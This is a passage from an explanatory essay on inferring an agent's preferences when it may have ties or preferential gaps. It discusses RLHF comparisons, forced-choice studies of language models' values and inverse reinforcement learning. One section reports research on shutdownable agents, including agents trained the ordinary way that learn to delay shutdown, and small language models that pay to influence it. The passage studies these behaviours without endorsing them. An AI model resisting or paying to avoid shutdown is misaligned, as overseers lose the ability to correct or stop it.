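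If each of the same 100,000 action sequences gets a random utility between 0 and 1 with unlimited precision, there are almost certainly no ties. But the average gap between neighbours in the ranking is about 10⁻⁵, and the smallest gap is typically around 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that misjudges utilities by even a millionth would not reliably choose the better of the two closest sequences.

The gaps shrink quickly as the agent acts for longer. The table gives average values for an agent with ten actions.

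| Steps | Sequences | Gap between best and second best | Smallest gap anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 8 | 100 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

By eight steps, the smallest gap is close to the precision limit of standard 64-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. A program that stored these utilities could round some different values to the same number, creating exact ties.

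If the agent's choices are always within 0.01 of optimal, it might produce any of the roughly 1,000 five-step sequences that are that close to the best. About 2% of all pairs of sequences, or 100 million pairs, have utilities that differ by less than 0.01. Choosing the utilities more carefully would not help much, because even evenly spaced utilities would be only 10⁻⁵ apart.

The best sequence can stand out more clearly when the utility function is simpler. Suppose each of the ten actions has a random value between 0 and 1, and the utility of a sequence is the undiscounted sum of its actions' values. The best sequence repeats the best action at every step, and the next-best sequences replace it once with the second-best action. The gap in utility between the best sequence and the next-best ones averages 0.09, however long the agent acts. An agent within 0.01 of optimal would then produce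 the best sequence for about 90% of random draws of the values. The next-best sequences all tie, because it makes no difference when the agent takes the second-best action, so a simple function of this kind still has far more ties than a random one.

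## What is inferred wrongly when a tie is taken for a preference

An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent has no ties can credit it with a preference it lacks, mistake the type of its utility function, or take it to be inconsistent. Researchers risk the same errors when they ask people or language models which of two options is better and don't let them answer that the two are equally good.

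### An invented preference

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a loading bay by the left corridor or the right one. The corridors are equally long and the robot's utility depends only on when it arrives, so it is indifferent between them. Its program calculates the utility of each route and, if several are equally good, takes the first on its list. The left corridor is listed first, so the robot takes it 100 times out of 100.

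An observer who assumes no ties concludes from a single trip that the robot prefers the left corridor, and the other 99 trips seem to confirm it. The observer would expect the robot to give up a little time or battery charge to keep using that corridor, and might spend money to keep it clear. In fact, the robot would switch to the right corridor as soon as the left one became a second slower.

The repetition is evidence against indifference settled by coin tosses. If the robot tossed a fair coin before each trip, the chance of 100 left turns would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But an indifferent robot with a fixed rule of turning left would make 100 left turns just as surely as a robot that prefers left. Suppose that before the first trip the observer gives a probability of 1/2 to a preference, 1/4 to indifference with coin tosses, and 1/4 to indifference with a fixed rule, and thinks that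 a preference or a rule is equally likely to favour either side. After one left turn, the probability that the robot prefers left is 1/2. After ten, it is almost 2/3, because coin tosses have become very unlikely, and further trips can never raise it above 2/3.

Software often breaks ties by a fixed rule. Many standard functions for finding the largest number in a list return the first one when several tie for largest.

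### The wrong utility type

In the original switch argument, an agent that always toggles a switch can have a time-independent utility function over the switch's position only if up and down tie. A paperclip maximizer could be next to a switch that has no effect on paperclips. An environment state then consists of a number of paperclips and a switch position, and 1,000 paperclips with the switch up are worth the same as 1,000 with it down. If the maximizer currently can't make more paperclips, toggling and doing nothing are equally good, and its tie-breaking rule might select toggling every time.

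An observer who assumes that different environment states have different values would apply the same argument and wrongly conclude that the agent cares about something other than the environment. The obvious alternative is a utility function over actions that assigns value to toggling. According to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, most traditional agents have environment-based utility functions and very few "natural" ones have action-based functions, so the observer would be rejecting a common type in favour of a rare one.

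The two descriptions predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If someone installs a paperclip machine, an agent that values only toggling will ignore it, while a paperclip maximizer will leave the switch and start the machine.

If the maximizer's rule had selected doing nothing, the observer would have identified the agent's type correctly, as one that cares about the environment, but would have wrongly inferred that it prefers the switch in its current position. The tie-breaking rule determines which error the observer makes, although the rule has nothing to do with the agent's goals.

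The risk is greatest for simple utility functions over world states, where the no-ties assumption is least plausible. A paperclip maximizer is indifferent to switches, lamps and doors that don't affect paperclips, so an observer who takes what it does with them as a preference can exclude the true utility function.

### False inconsistency

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a red, a blue and a green mug, and tosses a coin to choose between any two. It takes red over blue, blue over green, and green over red. No strict total order fits these choices, so an observer who assumes no ties must conclude that the agent is not maximising any fixed utility function over mugs. Yet coin tosses produce a cycle like this a quarter of the time. With ten tied mugs there are 120 groups of three, and on average 30 of them would form cycles.

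If the agent's preferences were strict, a trader could exploit it. The agent would pay a cent to exchange a green mug for a blue one, another to exchange blue for red, and a third to exchange red for green, and would end up with the same mug and three cents less. An indifferent agent might make all three exchanges for free, but it would not pay for any of them.

A fixed tie-breaking rule prevents such cycles if it ranks the mugs themselves, for example in alphabetical order. A rule that depends on how the mugs are presented can still make the agent look inconsistent. An agent that takes the nearer of two tied mugs may choose red today and blue tomorrow if the mugs have switched places.

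### Ties in people's comparisons

AI developers often train a reward function on people's judgments about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. The contractors could choose a clip, click "tie" if both looked about the same, or click "can't tell". The system labelled each pair by putting all the weight on the chosen clip, or half on each clip for a tie. It discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

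The reward function learns from these labels through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring clip 1 depends only on d, the total reward of clip 1 minus that of clip 2:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training adjusts the rewards to make the labels as probable as possible. A tie label is most probable when the two rewards are equal (d = 0), so training on it brings them closer. A preference label always becomes more probable as the winner's lead grows, so training on it widens the gap.

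If the contractors had been unable to report ties, each answer about a tied pair would have pushed the two rewards apart. Random answers would roughly cancel out over many similar pairs, but systematic ones would not. Suppose people who must pick one of two equally good clips choose the brighter one 80% of the time. The best-fitting difference in reward is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, the same as if they cared about brightness. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This allows for mistakes, but it does not identify ties, since the 10% is the same for tied clips as for clips with a clear winner.

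Christiano and colleagues wrote instructions that removed some ties in advance. Contractors comparing two clips of a one-legged hopping robot were to prefer the one in which it moved further to the right, and to compare its height only if the distances were roughly equal. For a pendulum, they warned contractors of "a lot of ties" in which it had fallen over. They also trained agents on simulated judgments that followed the true reward exactly. In Atari games with infrequent rewards, both clips fairly often had a reward of zero, so the simulated judgment was a tie. They note that such ties never made up a large majority of the data, and that ties are informative as long as they are not too common.

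The Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie only as a 50% chance of either choice. In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it with a third answer, on the idea that people report a preference only if the difference they perceive exceeds some threshold. With a parameter θ of at least 1 for the threshold, the probabilities are

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe⁻ᵈ)
P(clip 2 preferred) = 1 / (1 + θeᵈ)

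and the rest is the probability of a tie. If θ = 3 and the rewards are equal, people report a tie half the time and choose each clip a quarter of the time. If clip 1 is better by 2, they choose it about 71% of the time, choose clip 2 about 4% of the time, and still report a tie about 25% of the time. A reported tie is therefore evidence that the rewards are close, not that they are equal. The same extension is available for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward function, because it also starts from the Bradley–Terry model.

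People's answers may also depend on what they expect to happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps, for a total of −2. A person who thinks the left leads to a dead end will prefer the second clip despite its lower reward. To allow for this, Marklund and Van Roy add the reward the person expects after the clip to the reward within it.

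On this model, rewards can't be read directly from ties or preferences between clips. Two clips of equal length have the same total reward, but a person will prefer the one that ends nearer the treasure. A person may also report a tie between a one-step clip that ends six steps from the treasure and a two-step clip that ends five steps from it, because both routes take seven steps. It would be wrong to infer from this tie that the clips have equal reward. *SP3O* (2026), which describes a way to train agents on such comparisons without a reward function, also notes that people may prefer one of two clips with the same total reward because of its last state and action.

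### Forced choices by language models

Researchers now put similar questions to language models to find out what the models themselves prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

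They then fitted each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own mean and spread. The further apart two means are relative to the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. If most outcomes had been tied and the models had chosen at random, about a quarter of the triples would have formed cycles. The low rate of cycles is therefore good evidence against widespread random tie-breaking, but a model that broke its ties by a fixed ranking would also have few cycles.

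Some ties seemed to show up as order effects. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A", the first option, in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a way to express indifference when the prompt does not allow it. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option, which improved the fitted utilities' predictions of choices not used in the fit. An observer who saw only one order would have inferred a strict preference for the first option.

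The better fit shows that these answers should not count as strong preferences, but it does not show that the options are exactly tied. Suppose a model slightly prefers the car but has a stronger bias towards the first option. If the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of the first option and the preference adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the car, the model chooses the first option about 92% of the time when it is the car and 82% of the time when it is the money. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the car about 55% of the time. Ten answers per order are too few to reliably distinguish this from 50%. If the model always gave its most probable answer, it would choose the first option every time, and the preference would not affect its answers at all.

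GPT-4o also could not be exactly indifferent between the car and each amount for which it might give such answers. If the car tied with both $3,000 and $3,100, those two sums would have to tie with each other.

Mazeika and colleagues also count indifference against a model when they measure how complete its preferences are. They define preferences as complete if they cover every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed. But they estimate completeness from how decisively the model chooses, so a model that was indifferent between all outcomes would get the lowest possible score even though its preferences would be complete by their definition.

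### Giving models a neutral option

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others, and would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the lack of a neutral answer could explain this. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that answer in every comparison, so all the countries scored the same.

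The neutral answers do not settle whether this preference is invented, though it looks that way. A model may have learned to say that all lives are equal while its other choices favour some countries, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Random tie-breaking would also have given the countries roughly equal scores on the four-point scale, so if GPT-4o is indifferent, it must break these ties systematically.

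Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, whereas the exchange rates came from outcomes with different numbers of lives. If GPT-4o valued all lives equally and only broke ties in favour of Japan, it should have saved two Americans over one Japanese person. An exchange rate of ten to one would then be hard to explain, unless it came from the way Mazeika and colleagues calculated it. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form

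U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by δ, one life in the favoured country is worth e^(δ/a) lives in the other. A tenfold exchange rate requires δ = 2.3 if a = 1, but only δ = 0.23 if a = 0.1. When utility rises slowly with the number of lives, even a small difference caused by tie-breaking could therefore produce a large exchange rate.

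Neutral answers are common on other subjects too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. The models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and these made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. "Equal Preference" indicates a tie, but "Depends" may mean that the model would have a strict preference if it knew more.

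Mahajan and colleagues also compared models' rankings of 16 values with the values their choices favoured in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, agreement was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the values in the abstract and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. One would expect this rise if many of the original answers had been arbitrary choices between tied or nearly tied values.

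When models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained. Mahajan and colleagues exclude neutral answers because including them would create widespread ties and prevent each value from having its own rank. Their method therefore imposes something close to a strict total order on models that often answer neutrally when given the option.

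Leaving out ties can also exaggerate a preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities by Mazeika and colleagues' method, then tested whether models produced better work when success would bring about an outcome with higher fitted utility. Panels of three judges compared the work and could declare a tie, but the win rates excluded ties. If 100 comparisons produced 80 ties, 15 wins for one side and 5 for the other, the first side's win rate would be 75%, although it won only 15% of all comparisons.

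### When forced choices look inconsistent

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that language models' preferences are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues suggest. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose an outcome at least as often when the outcome improves. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version series had win rates that never fell as the outcome improved, although the models ordered the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

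Exact ties can't explain the other 40%. Suppose a model ranks the seven versions strictly and its preferences form a total preorder. Then at most one version can tie with a given comparison statement. Versions ranked below the statement lose to it and versions ranked above it win, so the win rate never falls from a lower version to a higher one, however the model breaks the tie.

The falls must have another cause, such as errors between nearly tied options, missing comparisons, or real inconsistency. Many of them seem small, since a curve that moves in only one direction accounts for about 93% of the variation in the seven win rates, on average. The choices could still have been close even though, as Ajayi and colleagues point out, the models usually chose the same option almost every time. They ran the models at a setting that favours the most probable answer, so even a slight leaning could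 produce 20 identical choices. As with the robot in the corridor, repeated choices are weak evidence of how strong a preference is.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. Suppose a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time. If it has one utility function with random noise, it should choose X over Z at a rate no lower than either of those rates. Ties broken by coin tosses satisfy this condition, because all three rates are then 50%. In nearly all cases, the models violated the condition by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

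Some violations could come from a model choosing at random on only certain pairs. If it chose X over Y and Y over Z 90% of the time, but picked at random between X and Z to avoid answering, it would violate the condition without having a cycle of strict preferences. Chawla and colleagues include random answers in their statistical model because language models often refuse to choose or say they are picking at random. However, for any one ranking, the statistical model gives every pair the same chance of a random answer.

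Random answers cannot explain the full cycles. When asked who should die in a car accident, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman's death over the athlete's. If the model were indifferent between all three, it could produce this cycle only by breaking ties with a rule that depended on the pair. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Violations also occurred when models judged which of two US cities had more people, so violations don't require ties in what the models value.

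### What a forced choice cannot show

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers indifference from the probabilities a model gives to the two answers. If the model is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option, each answer should have a probability of one half. Using these probabilities avoids the noise of repeated sampling, but equal probabilities can have causes other than indifference.

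| Answers when x and y appear in both orders | If x and y are tied | If they are not tied |
|---|---|---|
| Always x | A fixed rule favours x | The model prefers x |
| Always the first option | A fixed rule favours the first option | A bias towards the first option hides a weak preference |
| x half the time, in either order | The model picks at random | The model switches between opposite preferences |

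In the last row, a model that strictly prefers x half the time and y the other half gives the same answers as one that is always indifferent. Taking more samples can't distinguish the two, because it only makes the estimate of the 50% rate more precise.

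## Testing for ties, and inferring without the assumption

An observer who can change an agent's options may not have to assume that the agent has no ties. Making one of two options slightly better often shows whether they were tied. If that is impossible, the observer can replace the assumption with a different one, such as one about how the agent makes mistakes.

### Offering a small bonus

Suppose a robot always takes the left of two corridors, and the observer adds a bonus worth 0.01 units of utility to the right one. If the left corridor was better by 1, the robot keeps using it. The robot switches if the corridors were tied, but it also switches if the left was better by only 0.005, so the observer can't distinguish these two cases. With a small enough bonus, the observer could detect that difference but would still miss smaller ones. A switch therefore shows only that the gap was no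 larger than the bonus, and no finite series of tests can prove that two options are exactly tied.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this test in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In 2008 the economist Eric Danan formalized it for small changes of any kind, not only money. He showed that an agent's choices completely determine its preferences, including its ties, if its preferences are continuous, it always chooses a strictly better option when there is one, and every option has slightly better ones close to it.

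The last condition excludes an agent that is indifferent between everything, so the test doesn't answer the original objection. If such an agent always turns left out of habit, no bonus will make it switch, and it will seem to strongly prefer left. If it does switch, that isn't evidence against indifference, since every response is optimal for it. But the observer only has to assume that the agent wants the bonus, which is a much weaker assumption than the absence of ties.

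An observer can't easily know what an agent wants when the agent's utility type is in question. One solution is to choose a bonus that suits the hypothesis being tested. If the observer suspects that an agent that constantly toggles a switch is an idle paperclip maximizer, the observer can offer it one paperclip for each step at which it leaves the switch alone. An idle maximizer will then stop toggling at once.

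### When a bonus settles nothing

Some pairs of options are neither tied nor ranked. Suppose a person is torn between becoming a teacher and becoming a sailor, and leans toward different careers on different days. If the two careers were tied, an extra $10 a year for either one would make the person prefer it. If the person remains torn no matter which career gets the extra $10, they have a preferential gap between the two.

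| Relation between A and B | Choice with a bonus on A | Choice with a bonus on B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better by more than the bonus | A | A |
| A and B are tied | A | B |
| Preferential gap | either | either |

The observer has to try the bonus on each option more than once. A person who habitually picks A whenever there is a gap will give the same answers as someone who strictly prefers A.

A utility function that assigns each option a single number can't represent a gap. If teaching and teaching with an extra $10 both had the same utility as sailing, the $10 would be worth nothing. Preferences with such a gap therefore don't form a total preorder, let alone a strict total order.

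The premise that preferences form a strict total order thus rules out both ties and gaps, which are pairs the agent does not rank. If gaps are possible but ties are not, an agent that picks coffee over tea shows only that it does not prefer tea to coffee. Suppose it also picks tea over water and coffee over water. Only one strict total order fits these choices, but seven partial orders do. (A partial order here is a transitive ranking without ties that may have gaps.) In one of the seven, the agent has no preference between any of the drinks. That ranking fits any other set of choices too, so the objection from indifference still applies even without ties.

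### Agents designed to have gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building preferential gaps into AI agents. An agent with goals may resist shutdown because it can achieve more if it keeps running. Making it indifferent between early and late shutdown would be a fragile solution, because any small advantage of staying on would break the tie, just as a small bonus does.

Thornley's agents have preferences only between trajectories with the same number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer three coins to two if it runs for four steps either way, but it would have no preference between collecting two coins in four steps and a hundred coins in eight. The agent is designed to violate the assumption of a total order. An observer who assumed a total order and saw the agent choose the longer run once would wrongly conclude that it prefers to avoid shutdown.

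Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition doesn't distinguish ties from gaps, and it counts a fixed habit as a preference.

Their agents move around a small grid and collect coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, but entering one square delays shutdown by another four. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to delay shutdown and take the more valuable coin.

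To prevent this, the researchers group many runs in the same grid into a series, and pay less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In run i of the series, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second run has its reward multiplied by about 0.95, and one that changes length has it multiplied by about 1.05. After ten runs of the same length, the factors are 0.59 and 1.69.

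The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half and then collect as much as that length allows. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the reward for a whole series does this.

They measure usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always picks the same one to 1 if it picks each half the time. They trained ten agents with each reward function, for 131,072 runs per agent.

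| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reward that discounts repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. The new reward function therefore almost completely changed how the agents chose between lengths, while making them slightly less useful.

These numbers don't show a gap, because two tied runs would also produce a 50/50 split. The bonus test would be to change a coin's value and see whether the same agent still chooses at random. Thornley and colleagues varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1, and they didn't divide by m. Neutrality exceeded 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. But they trained new agents for each value, so this shows that the training method tolerates unequal rewards but doesn't show that any single agent would pass the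 bonus test.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues later came closer to a bonus test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Neutrality on the new grids averaged 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, two standard training algorithms. If an agent's utility depended only on the coins it collected, its best short run and its best long run would be very unlikely to tie across many grids with different coins. The result is some evidence of gaps, though an average of 0.75 is compatible with clear preferences in some grids. Usefulness was 0.74 with PPO and 0.75 with A2C, 11% and 18% higher than for agents trained in the ordinary way. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

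They also trained a language model on written versions of the grids, in which it picked one of five courses of action. In testing, the model scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

### Paying to influence shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent can choose between run lengths at random without resisting shutdown at random. In the real world, resistance rarely fixes the length of a run. It changes the probabilities of different lengths, and the agent usually has to give something up to resist. An agent that is content to choose between lengths at random has no reason to give anything up just to change their probabilities.

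Cullen and colleagues call the resulting rule Neutrality+. The agent compares options that could lead to the same set of lengths by adding up their expected utilities for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose that allowing shutdown gives a 90% chance of a short run and a 10% chance of a long one, with expected utilities of 5 and 10. Resisting reverses the probabilities but uses up resources, which lowers the utilities to 4 and 9. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser compares 5.5 with 8.5 and resists. A neutral agent compares 5 + 10 = 15 with 4 + 9 = 13 and allows the shutdown. If resisting used no resources, the two sums would be equal and the rule would favour neither option, so the argument depends on the assumption that resisting uses some.

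Another useful test is to offer the agent influence over shutdown at a price. An agent that strictly prefers longer or shorter runs has a reason to pay, while one with a tie or a gap between them does not. A LessWrong post about the same project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports such a test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the average probability of paying to influence shutdown was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less for each model. A fully neutral agent would never pay, so the models' preferences about length became much weaker but did not clearly disappear.

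Gaps have their own drawback. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent often should prefer a longer run, because it can do more good in one. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit and that the measure of usefulness doesn't reflect it, since both agents score 1. The neutral agent still collects at least half as much as the ordinary one when there are two lengths to choose from. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would better match what people mean by "useful", but reject it as a target because an agent that maximised it would prefer longer runs.

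### Utilities with several numbers

An observer who wants to allow for incomparable trajectories can give each trajectory a list of numbers instead of a single utility. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) does this for people's judgments about trajectories. One trajectory is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on every number in the list. Two trajectories tie if their lists are identical, and they are incomparable if each scores higher than the other on some number.

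Two numbers per run are enough to represent the preferences of Thornley's agents. If every run contains fewer than ten coins, we can assign the pair (n, 10 + n) to a short run with n coins and the pair (10 + n, n) to a long run with n coins. An extra coin raises both numbers, so the agent prefers it if the length stays the same. But every long run has a higher first number and a lower second number than every short run, so the agent does not rank runs of different lengths.

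Drago and colleagues prove that finding the shortest lists for a given set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They offer a faster method that may produce longer lists than necessary. Each list has as many numbers as the largest set of trajectories in which no two are comparable. For one of Thornley's agents with ten possible lengths, that is ten numbers, although two would be enough.

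This approach describes ties and gaps but doesn't help an observer detect them. Drago and colleagues start from a person's stated comparisons, in which "equally good" and "can't compare" are different answers, but an agent that only makes choices gives neither answer.

### Assuming that mistakes follow a pattern

If an agent makes mistakes, their frequency can show how strong its preferences are. In the Bradley–Terry model, an agent chooses each of two tied options half the time, but if their utilities differ by 1, it chooses the better one 73% of the time. The hypothesis that an agent is totally indifferent can therefore be tested against its behavior. If a robot turns left 90 times in 100, that record is about 10¹⁶ times more likely under a preference that makes it turn left 90% of the time than under indifference.

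The same idea extends to agents that act over several steps. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing, with future mistakes taken into account. The probability of the action is

π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

where β measures how noisy the agent is and V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a policy maximises expected reward plus β times the randomness of the agent's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for any β above 0 each reward function has exactly one policy of this kind. A reward of zero everywhere no longer makes every policy optimal, but predicts that the agent will choose evenly between its actions.

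The model also reduces what remains unknown about the rewards. In a world without chance, rearranging the formula gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γV(s′) + β ln π(a | s)

where s′ is the next state. The last term takes the place of the unknown shortfall for an agent that never errs, and the observer can calculate it from the frequency of the action, as long as β is known. Only the values V remain free, which means that the reward function is identifiable up to potential shaping. If β is unknown too, so is the scale of the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a result of this kind in 2021 for worlds with finitely many states and actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to worlds in which states and actions can vary continuously.

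Noisy choices can reveal an agent's utility type even without the no-ties assumption. Suppose an agent toggles a switch 90% of the time from either position. If its utility depends only on the switch's position, it chooses between the same two outcomes wherever it starts. Moving from up to down 90% of the time would mean that it values down more highly, so it should move from down to up only 10% of the time. The two toggling probabilities must therefore add up to 100%. Here they add up to 180%, so no utility function over the switch's positions fits, not even a constant one. This is true even if the utilities vary with time, provided that the observer has seen the agent start from both positions at the same time step.

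Some types cannot be excluded. A reward of β ln π(a | s) makes any policy π optimal in this sense, as long as π gives every action some probability. A function of both states and actions can therefore always explain what the agent does.

Fixed habits also remain a problem. On this model, the robot that breaks ties by always turning left looks like a robot with an extremely strong preference. The model replaces the assumption that there are no ties with the assumption that the agent chooses tied options equally often, which can be just as wrong. More data won't necessarily expose the error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the estimate falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories observed, even if no reward function of that form fits the agent. But in that case the estimate approaches the reward function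 of that form that best predicts the behaviour, and for the left-turning robot this is one that gives a higher reward for the left corridor.

### Comparing goals by how well they predict

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use noisy choice to compare utility functions over different variables. For each variable, they look for the utility function whose predictions best fit the agent's decisions. They then measure how much better those predictions are than predicting that every action is equally likely. A constant utility function gives that same prediction, so it scores zero.

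If the agent that toggles a switch 90% of the time finds it up as often as down, a utility function over actions can predict the 90% correctly, which scores about 0.53 bits per decision. A utility function over the switch's positions can only raise the predicted probability of toggling from one position by lowering it from the other. Its best prediction is therefore 50% for both, which scores zero. The measure thus supports a goal about toggling over a goal about the switch's position.

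The comparison is less informative if one variable includes another. A utility function over actions and positions together can ignore the positions, so it never scores lower than one over actions alone. If the scores are equal, the observer has to appeal to simplicity again to prefer the narrower goal. The score also doesn't distinguish habits from goals, since it depends only on how predictable the agent's decisions are.

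### Changing the environment

Two explanations that fit equally well in one environment may predict different behavior in another. Suppose a green button lights a lamp and a grey button does nothing, and an agent with β = 1 presses green 90% of the time. Let the light be worth x to the agent and pressing green be worth y. The observer learns only that x + y is about 2.2, so the agent may care about the lamp, the button or both.

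The observer then swaps the wires, so that grey lights the lamp, and makes sure the agent knows. Pressing green now gains y but loses x, so its advantage is y − x. Together with the first result, this determines both values.

| Presses green after the swap | Value of the light (x) | Value of pressing green (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 2.2 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% of the time | 0 | 2.2 |

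Cao and colleagues prove a similar general result. If an observer sees a noisy agent in two environments with the same rewards but sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had already studied observers who can choose the environments, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They found that an observer who can set any dynamics can learn as much about the rewards as is possible in principle, with only a small number of experiments.

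Changing the environment doesn't remove the need for an assumption about ties if the agent never errs. If the agent always presses green before the swap and always presses grey afterwards, the light must be worth at least as much as either button, which is also true if the light and the buttons are all worth nothing.

### Simplicity and irrational agents

A preference for simple explanations seems to offer another way to reject indifference, particularly indifference combined with an elaborate habit. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that it fails, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards into actions. A person's planner includes their biases and mistakes. Many combinations lead to the same policy, including these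 three:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the worst action | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the policy whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere |

Each of the three can be described with a description of the policy and a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because one can work out the policy from the explanation. All three are therefore almost as simple as a correct explanation can be. The true account of what a person wants and where they go wrong is probably longer, since it also has to say which of their actions are mistakes. A simplicity prior may therefore favour the indifferent agent, in the third row, over the true account.

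Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the last step is unproven. The shortest description of a person's policy might begin with what they want and how they plan, in which case the true explanation would be about as simple as the other three. He also argued that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. These objections weaken the claim that simplicity is evidence against the true explanation, but they don't show that it is evidence for it, because the other three remain almost as short.

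A more practical reply is to learn the planner separately. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues studied how to learn a person's biases from tasks in which the rewards are known, and then use those biases to infer the rewards in other tasks. They also considered assuming that the person is close to optimal. Either way, the observer relies on something beyond the person's behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann say it must.

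### Looking inside the agent

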